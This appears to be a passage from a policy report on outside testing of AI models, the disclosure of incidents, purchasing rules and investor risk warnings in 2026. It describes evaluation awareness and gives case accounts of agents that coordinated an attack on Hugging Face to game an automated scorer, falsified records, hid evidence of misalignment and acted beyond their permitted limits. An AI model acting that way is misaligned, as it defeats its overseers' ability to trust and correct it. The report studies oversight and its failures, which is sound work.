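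Developers can also decline this kind of test. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, a few weeks after AISI published an unflattering report on the older Mythos 5. Nothing shows that Anthropic was reacting to that report, but a tester that relies on a company's goodwill has to consider that publishing another critical report could lead the company to withhold access.

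### When the model suspects a test

Outside testers are no better than companies at hiding a test from the model. A model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) can look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it suspects a test in 500 of the runs. If it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious and misbehaves in 2% of the other runs, the testers will see ten cases of misbehavior, a rate of 1%. In ordinary use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate will be close to 2%. Suppose instead that the model attacks only when it thinks the target is fake, and does so in 24% of its suspicious runs. The testers will see 120 attacks, a rate of 12%, but in ordinary use there will be almost none.

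That 12% matches the rate in the Astra card. Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it, but AISI could not tell how much these suspicions had influenced the rate. If Astra attacked only after correctly working out that the targets were fake, the result would be much less worrying. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted limits. A model that is willing to attack fake targets may therefore attack a real one that it wrongly believes is fake.

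Testers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, which they can see only if the developer allows it. Apollo Research found that 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting mentioned the possibility of a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo could not make the more useful comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

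OpenAI has full access to Astra but faces a similar difficulty. It used another model to look for cases in which Astra's good behavior seemed to result from reasoning about oversight. OpenAI acknowledges that this method depends on interpreting what Astra wrote and can't establish why it behaved as it did.

A developer can build a more realistic test than an outsider can, though the outsider has less reason to want a good result. The company based its coding simulation on real work, while AISI had to invent its exercises and use language models to simulate the internet. Even so, signs of evaluation awareness were much more common in Astra's simulated tasks (9.6%) than in the original conversations (0.76%), which came from several models.

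### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Real incidents avoid part of this problem because the harm is real whatever the model believes. The best-documented is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

On 8 July OpenAI began a set of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, some running on Sol and others on an unreleased model. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack, though many had recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

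According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark. The outside team, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to make the scorer pass them. That is more worrying than stealing answers to one test, since developers use automated scorers throughout training and evaluation.

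The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy, but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back and provided more.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The team paraphrased some of the rest. It also stated at the front of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions. Such a statement is useful in any report that a company can censor, because readers learn whether the investigators think something important is missing, even if they can't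 learn what it is.

A bigger limitation is that OpenAI asked the team to investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The Next Web describes a "months-long breakout" before the attack. The outside team could therefore establish much about how the agents behaved in July, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them in the spring.

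The evidence was also difficult to use. There was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, the agents had successfully falsified small passages.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Air-accident investigators don't face this pressure, because the law requires airlines to cooperate.

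OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. METR and Redwood wrote one report together, so there was a single outside check, although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to reports from two independent firms. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

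### How long the 2026 incidents took to become public

The table lists the Hugging Face attack with five other incidents from the same year. For several of them, it is unclear when the developer discovered what had happened.

| Incident | Date of event | Discovery | Became public | Lag from event | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI agents | 11–13 July | OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July | 3 to 5 days | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI |
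| Anthropic and OpenAI models act outside an AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 7 to 10 days | AISI |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Up to 4 months | Anthropic |
| Meta's case | Unclear | Unclear | August | Unclear | Meta |
| Australian Medicare portal, entered by an OpenAI agent | June | Unclear | September | About 3 months | Confirmed by Australia's prime minister |
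| Google's case | May | Unclear | September | About 4 months | Google, after a press report |

Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had broken in, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, it made that connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Next Web is therefore partly right to credit OpenAI with revealing the incident itself, as is Help Net Security in reporting that Hugging Face disclosed the breach first. The shortest lag in the table reflects Hugging Face's alertness more than OpenAI's openness.

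A long lag between an incident and its disclosure can mean that the company discovered the incident late or that it delayed reporting it. Outsiders can't tell which without the date of discovery. For example, Anthropic's evaluations had gone wrong as early as April. If the company learned of this in late July, it disclosed the problem quickly but had monitored its tests poorly. If it knew in May, its monitoring worked but it was slow to disclose the problem. A law or standard for reporting incidents would need to require the dates of both the incident and its discovery.

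AI models tried to deceive real people and organisations during an AISI cybersecurity exercise. AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found problems in ten runs. It counted 19 separate events, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first event. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, dates the institute's public report to 4 August, a week after the alarm.

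That record shows that disclosure within a week is possible, although AISI had an easier decision than a company would, because the models belonged to others and its job is to find such behaviour. But AISI also had reason to be embarrassed. Its *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

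A developer can cite those conditions in its defence. OpenAI pointed out in its account that only two of the 19 events involved its model. It also distinguished between the systems the instructions named as out of bounds and the boundary AISI intended. The distinction is fair, since unclear instructions make misbehaviour more likely. But customers also write unclear instructions, so the result is still relevant to them.

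The timing of disclosure can affect purchases. Customers could start using Astra on 3 September, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not confirm until the second half of the month that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal and opened non-public files in the Medicare case. The first customers had OpenAI's claims about authorised scope but not his confirmation.

The table can't show which developer has the safest models. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will appear more often than one that does neither. The six incidents are also a small part of the total. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR has since called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or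 at least review the company's investigation.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under California's SB 53, even though hundreds of its agents had broken into another company. The law requires companies to report only "critical safety incidents", and most of the definition of that term concerns death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack exposed data and disrupted a company but injured nobody.

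One part of the definition covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This part comes closest to what happened, because the agents looked for ways to falsify their own records. But the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a benchmark's scorer, and that the falsifications the investigators found were small.

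The gap extends beyond this case, because a model can break into many organisations without causing an injury or $1 billion in damage, and the victims may not know whose model it was. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be extended 18 days later. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI's earlier conduct over the law, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

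### What earlier reports had said about such behaviour

Some warnings were public before July. In its 26 June post on Sol, METR wrote that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misalignment. Twelve days after the post, OpenAI started the tests that led to the attack.

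METR had found the incidents partly reassuring, and it named extensive monitoring of internal use as one of OpenAI's good practices. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch overt misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The attack weakens that argument, because agents coordinated for days and OpenAI identified them as its own only after the victim had gone public.

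Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI did not monitor everything. According to the Astra card, the company's earlier monitoring covered employees' use of Codex and many of its large training runs, and it has now been expanded to all of Astra's work with tools, including evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so METR could have been right about the monitoring it knew of and still have been too reassured by it.

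METR's other warning, which has held up better, was that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that kind of improvement for Astra and said it had become less able to monitor the model. METR also wrote that nobody could determine whether a model had really improved by testing the finished version from outside, because that requires deep access to the company's systems.

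Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could reproduce some of the behaviour. Sol speculated about finding other agents in 43% of a sample of runs on problems similar to those behind the attack, compared with under 4% for Astra. In another test, OpenAI gave each model a simulated message board containing improper instructions. Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did.

These results suggest that OpenAI has reduced a known problem, but they also show how much such tests depend on the last incident. In the same part of the card, OpenAI says that none of its measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user in Codex, although it had noticed this happening in internal testing. AISI similarly found that past incidents had helped it design useful tests, but that finding failures no earlier model had shown remained "an urgent and open technical question".

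### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went first, promising to give a team "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies and several others signed a voluntary White House accord and promised in it to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

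The case for such access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but METR's experience with Sol supports the case for access.

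An embedded evaluator could check many things that a reader of a system card must take on trust. Like an auditor under the Illinois law, it could find results that a developer had left out. It could compare when incidents happened with when staff discovered them. It could also study what models do in real internal work, and so rely less on simulations that the models might recognise.

Anthropic has made more progress than OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR such access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis, a clear improvement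 on METR's terms for Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions.

Over the previous year, METR had carried out several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Such a review can expose weak arguments in the company's reasoning, but it depends on the evidence the company supplies. With employee-like access, METR can look for evidence that Anthropic did not think to include.

Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check. He argues that it is too small, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The objection is persuasive, because a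 bank cannot remove those supervisors.

His conclusion goes too far, though. METR can't force Anthropic to change anything, but if it is free to publish, it can tell the public about a broken promise. Anthropic could end the arrangement, just as it reportedly left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, but people would notice and ask why. This gives METR some influence if its staff are willing to risk the relationship.

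Financial ties are a separate problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fee, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which avoids the conflict of interest but limits how many people they can send.

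OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It also called them a first phase, so it may still widen the access.

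Evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't judge it without knowing what the employees shared. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both sides, and an evaluator could publish them without revealing secrets.

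## How customers use and check safety reports

Customers can ask for documents before they buy, write conditions into the contract and try the model on their own work, but most can't place evaluators inside a developer. Governments publish their purchasing rules, so outsiders can see what public buyers ask for. Private buyers' contracts are usually confidential.

### What US agencies ask for

The US Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In December 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires agencies buying a large language model to ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses; a model, system or data card; guides for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. A developer that wants federal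 customers therefore has a commercial reason to write some kind of card.

However, the memorandum carries out an executive order against "woke AI", and agencies collect the documents mainly to check that a model answers factual questions truthfully and is politically neutral. Agencies can request more, such as the results of bias tests or a list of changes made to satisfy a foreign government, but Vought wanted these extra requests to focus on the same two principles. The memorandum doesn't cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An agency may consider the parts of a system card about those risks when it compares bids if its criteria include them.

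Vought's memorandum also set no minimum standard for the model card, so a two-page card could satisfy the request as well as Anthropic's 190-page report on Opus 5. Many agencies buy through resellers, which can pass on only what the developer gives them, and Vought told agencies to allow for this. An agency that makes only the minimum request receives the developer's own account of its model and processes, without a test of either.

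The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) followed in May and includes a contract clause that goes well beyond OMB's minimum. In September the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, issued its own clause. The table compares OMB's minimum and the two agencies' clauses.

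| | OMB memorandum | Department of Energy | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from the vendor | Use policy, card, user guides, feedback channel | Similar documents, plus known risks and, on request, adversarial tests before release | Changes made for foreign governments, and a summary of the steps a model records as it works |
| Testing | Agency may ask for the vendor's bias results | Vendor tests for bias and rechecks compliance every year, and the system needs validation before use | Government may run its own automated tests |
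| Notice of changes | Agency should consider asking for updated documents | Advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety | 30 days before replacing a model, and seven days for weaker safeguards or performance |
| If the vendor fails | Agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct the problem | Agency can withhold payment, suspend features or end the contract | Government can suspend use at any time |

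The Department of Energy's validation tests the model itself for accuracy, bias, security flaws and robustness, but the department doesn't specify whether its own staff or the vendor should run these tests. For now, the rules don't cover the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate the department's sites.

GSA's clause gives the government a clearer right to check a vendor's claims. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, officials may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor they choose. They could test the product their staff will use, with its filters on, whereas the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra with some filters off. The clause doesn't require these tests, so an agency without specialists may never run them.

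GSA softened other parts after receiving more than 75 comments and criticism from industry. The June draft required vendors to ensure that a model was truthful and neutral. The final version requires only "reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The Department of Energy's clause still requires neutral default behaviour, so a company that sells the same model to both agencies may have to meet two standards.

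Many contractors build products on another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that these contractors are still responsible for meeting the clause even though they don't control the model. They therefore need their own agreements with the developers to learn about changes and incidents in time.

Contractors must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, but only if it affects a model used for the contract and may affect government data. If a US agency had been using the OpenAI model that entered Australia's Medicare portal, the vendor probably would not have had to tell the agency under this rule, because the files belonged to someone else. The agency would still have had good reason to reconsider what it let the model do.

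British guidance leaves more to the buyer. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* covers each stage of a purchase, including an impact assessment of the buyer's intended use during planning, criteria for choosing a supplier, and security testing of the product once the contract is running. A separate government note, *PPN 017*, suggests asking suppliers to disclose whether they used AI to write their bids. The answer may help an official judge the bid, but not the safety of a model the supplier is selling.

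### What EU law gives companies that build on a model

Private companies in the EU that build an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model have a legal right to some information about that model. The AI Act calls these companies "downstream providers". Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the model's developer must give them documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets.

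The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that developers must give companies building products with their models. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence, along with information on the data used to train and test it. Developers must include test results in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but those results are not on the list for customers. The list therefore doesn't entitle a company building a medical product to any error rate.

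Developers that signed the EU Code of Practice use a form that, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, indicates which items go to downstream providers (companies that build on the developer's model) and which go to the authorities. The law firm Freshfields explains that a downstream provider can request more information if it shows why that information is needed to understand the model or meet its own legal duties. The developer then normally has 14 days to reply. A medical software company could make a good case for seeing tests for invented drug doses. It would find it harder to justify a request for the details of a biological weapons test, so this right won't get it more detail on every part of a system card.

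Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Companies that build on exempt models may have only the public model card, which often leaves out basic items. Chae and colleagues examined 500 popular open-weight models and found that only 106 had an acceptable use policy.

A downstream provider that doesn't receive the information it is owed can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It must give its name, explain why it qualifies and provide enough information for officials to assess the alleged violation. A complaint could lead the AI Office to demand documents or evaluate the model. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a small company might still hesitate to complain about a supplier on which its whole product depends.

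An organisation that only uses a finished product has no equivalent way to complain. The channel accepts complaints only from downstream providers. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but excludes complaints about model developers' duties. A hospital that buys a chatbot from a software company therefore depends on that company to request the documents and to complain if they don't arrive.

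Customers also have a practical reason to care whether a developer complies. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that regulators will issue more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves that it complies could hurt a business more than a fine.

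### Questionnaires, certificates and insurance

Buyers without a legal right to documents often send vendors a questionnaire, which may cover where the vendor stores data, who tested the model and how the vendor handles complaints. The answers are the vendor's own claims, not a test of the model or the company's processes. A buyer can make the questionnaire more useful by asking for the date of each test and the exact version tested, and by making the answers part of the contract, so that a false answer is a breach.

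A certificate adds an outside check, usually of the company rather than the product. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. An auditor from a certification body reads the company's documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. The auditor might confirm that managers review safety tests before each release but doesn't repeat those tests, so a company could earn the certificate and still sell a model that often gets things wrong. Buyers can check the certificate's scope to see whether it covers all or only part of the business.

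A SOC 2 report is a security attestation in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects the data and systems in its care. A Type 1 report covers the design of those protections on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. Either could help a buyer decide whether to trust a vendor with confidential files, but neither measures how often the vendor's model invents facts.

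According to Legal 500, contractors under GSA's clause may use subcontractors' attestations and existing audit or certification material to show that they vetted those subcontractors. An agency could then rely on a contractor that relies on a certificate, without the agency, the contractor or the certifier having tested the model.

Contract terms can give the buyer the right to test the model, to hear about changes and to recover losses. GSA can insist on its terms because its clause overrides the vendor's commercial agreement. A smaller buyer will usually have to start from the vendor's standard terms and negotiate.

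An insurer's conditions could be more informative than a questionnaire, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. If it charged much less to cover a model that outsiders had tested, buyers could infer that it considered the model less risky, much as they can infer quality from a warranty. But an insurer can also protect itself by excluding harm caused by AI or by asking the buyer to complete another questionnaire. Insurance leads to a test of the model only if the insurer pays for one or requires it.

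### What buyers say and what they choose

Buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them, and vendors' disclosures are largely inadequate, according to workshop findings published by Wired-Gov. techUK, a British technology trade association, held the workshop in May 2026. Maria Axente, founder of the consultancy Responsible Intelligence, argued there that organisations treat buying AI as a commercial task separate from governance, which leaves them exposed to risks they may not understand.

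If this is typical, many professional buyers are less sceptical than you would expect from their jobs, because someone who never opens a card can't notice a missing test. But people at a workshop already take an interest in the subject, so their discussion can't establish what share of buyers request a card, and it is even weaker evidence of what buyers do after reading one.

Chae and colleagues found no link between a model's number of downloads and the depth of its safety documentation. This is some indirect evidence that users didn't favour the better-documented models.

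This is weak evidence about organisations that pay for AI, because downloads aren't purchases and the researchers measured documentation crudely, by counting safety and governance terms. All 500 models were among the most popular on Hugging Face, so the comparison can't show whether poor documentation kept other models from becoming popular. A company might also ignore a model card because it ran better tests itself.

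In the Stanford index, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher, which suggests that customer demand may increase disclosure, but the index doesn't show whether their customers had demanded the information. Federal purchasing records could eventually provide a better test. Agencies now have to request cards from vendors, so researchers with access to the bids could compare the winners' cards with the losers' and check whether price or performance explains who won.

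### A hospital chooses between two models

Suppose a hospital that sends 40,000 discharge letters a year wants a model to draft them. The letters tell a patient's family doctor about diagnoses and medicines. Model A comes with a 200-page system card, while Model B comes with a six-page card and a report by an outside auditor. The auditor examined how the developer handles customer data, approves changes to its models and responds to incidents, but did not test the model.

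| The hospital's question | Model A's long card | Model B's short card and audit | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will it make a serious error in our letters? | Scores on general medical tests | A few benchmark scores | A trial on the hospital's own letters |
| What happens to patients' data? | Probably little | Whether the company followed its data rules during the audit | Contract terms, with regular audits |
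| Will we know before the model changes? | Perhaps a log of past changes | Whether the company follows a procedure for approving changes | A notice period in the contract |
| Will we hear about incidents? | Incidents known when the developer wrote the card | Whether the company has a procedure for telling customers | A deadline and a clear definition in the contract |

The long card still has some value. Letters from other clinics could contain hidden instructions meant to make the model do something harmful, and a good system card reports how often such attacks succeed, as OpenAI did for Astra. If Model B's card has no such result, the hospital should ask for one.

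Neither card gives the error rate the hospital needs. For example, Astra's score on HealthBench Professional can't be converted into the share of letters with a wrong dose. The hospital could have both models draft letters for the same 200 past patients and ask doctors to mark the drafts without telling them which model wrote each one.

Suppose the doctors find no serious errors in Model A's drafts and four in Model B's. Model A's true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the 95% confidence limit), or almost 600 faulty drafts a year. The result also wouldn't prove that Model A is more accurate. If the models were equally accurate, each error would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and all four would come from the same model about one time in eight.

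A trial with 1,000 patients would be much more informative, but the doctors would have to mark 2,000 drafts, which would take about 167 hours at five minutes each. The hospital could save time by starting with patients who take many medicines, though the error rate for them would probably be higher than for other patients.

The audit gives Model B an advantage on data handling, but it describes only what the auditor saw at the time, so the contract has to cover what happens later. GSA's clause bars vendors from training models on government data without permission. It also requires them to delete that data, along with backups and any customised versions of the model, when the contract ends. A hospital could ask for the same terms to protect patients' records.

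Changes to the model could make the trial results out of date. With 30 days' notice of a replacement, the hospital could run the same letters through the new version before switching. Notice after the switch is less useful. If a vendor had seven days to report a change that made the model less accurate, the hospital might produce about 770 letters before it found out.

The hospital would also need a broader definition of an incident than GSA's, which concerns threats to data. If another hospital found that the model sometimes left allergies out of medical letters, no data would have leaked, but every customer using the model for such letters would want to know. The contract should therefore cover serious errors that other customers report, with those customers' names and patients' details removed.

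If a larger trial finds that one model makes far fewer serious errors, the hospital should probably choose that model, provided the developer accepts reasonable terms on data, changes and incidents. If the two perform about equally, the audit is a good reason to prefer Model B. But if only Model A's developer will agree to those terms, Model A is the safer purchase, because the hospital can enforce a contract but not an audit report. A single hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large developer, so it may do better to negotiate jointly with others.

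## What developers tell investors about the same risks

A hospital has to negotiate for the right to rely on what a developer tells it, but US law gives a similar right to people who buy newly issued shares. They can sue if the company's description of its business was misleading. Anthropic published its description for investors in 2026, so readers can compare what it says about the company's models with what Anthropic tells customers.

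The description is called a prospectus, and it forms the main part of the registration statement, or Form S-1, that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It published the filing on 26 October, amended it on 2 November, and amended it again on 10 November to add a price range. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO. Trading began on 19 November.

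### Why a prospectus contains so many warnings

A risk factor is a passage in which a company describes something that could make its shares lose value. SEC rules require companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky, and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact. They can also sue if it leaves out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Congress made the rule this strict because buyers of new shares, like readers of a system card, depend heavily on a seller who knows much more than they do.

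Damages under Section 11 could be far larger than the $1 million per violation that a false statement can cost under California's SB 53. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If a false statement came to light and pushed them 10% below that price, and every buyer in the offering claimed, the damages could reach about $8.1 billion. However, Section 11 covers only the part of a loss that falls below the offer price. The shares first traded at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so they would have to fall by more than a quarter from there before anyone could claim a loss.

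A company faces no such liability for warning too much. Suppose its lawyers think an accident has a one in 1,000 chance, and that investors would win $10 billion if it happened without a warning. A paragraph about the accident is then worth $10 million to the company, far more than it costs to write. An accident with a one in five chance is worth a paragraph too. The lawyers will probably write that each accident "could" happen, so a reader can't tell which is 200 times more likely.

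The SEC requires a short summary when the risk factors exceed 15 pages, which discourages padding, but it doesn't certify what companies write. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff do comment on drafts, and The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) says that they may ask a company to support a claim or expand its discussion of a risk.

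A warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Facebook under a related securities rule. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, and the investors alleged that it already knew of such misuse.

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28%, to risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%, according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX's business includes rockets and satellites as well as xAI, so only some of those 38 pages can concern AI.

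As with system cards, page counts are a poor guide to candour. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic also has to explain an unusual structure, in which its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters while a separate trust elects most of the board.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus, so nobody can yet make the same comparison for it. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported OpenAI's draft on 8 June, a week after Anthropic's, but OpenAI then delayed its plans. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

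Many of Anthropic's warnings would apply to any company that trains large models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes a warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" and describes another about the concentration of advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan. Other warnings concern topics that system cards cover. The best known is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with great autonomy.

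*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that bears directly on evaluation awareness. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and the company warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce faults into later models.

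The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes another warning from Anthropic, that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". The company might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Any system card may omit such capabilities, since a developer can report only the ones it looked for.

In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic had not judged any existing model to have crossed the threshold, and that the company promised to keep people involved in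 developing AI even if full automation became possible.

Inc. Russia also reports Anthropic's admission that it had used AI to develop models and had failed to recognise jumps in their capabilities until development was complete. An investor learns more from this than from the warning about emergent capabilities, because the failure has already happened.

The quoted warnings about catastrophe include no probabilities, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The financial sections are much more exact. Anthropic left a table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing, then filled it in on 2 November when it disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion. Accounting rules also required it to update its financial statements if the offering took effect on or after 13 November,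 but no comparable rule requires a company to estimate how likely its model is to escape control.

Safety spending is also hard to determine. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes a $200 million commitment to study AI's economic and social effects with governments, but press accounts give no total for safety research or testing. An annual total would let investors see whether safety's share of spending was rising or falling, though not whether the work was any good.

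### Four claims in three documents

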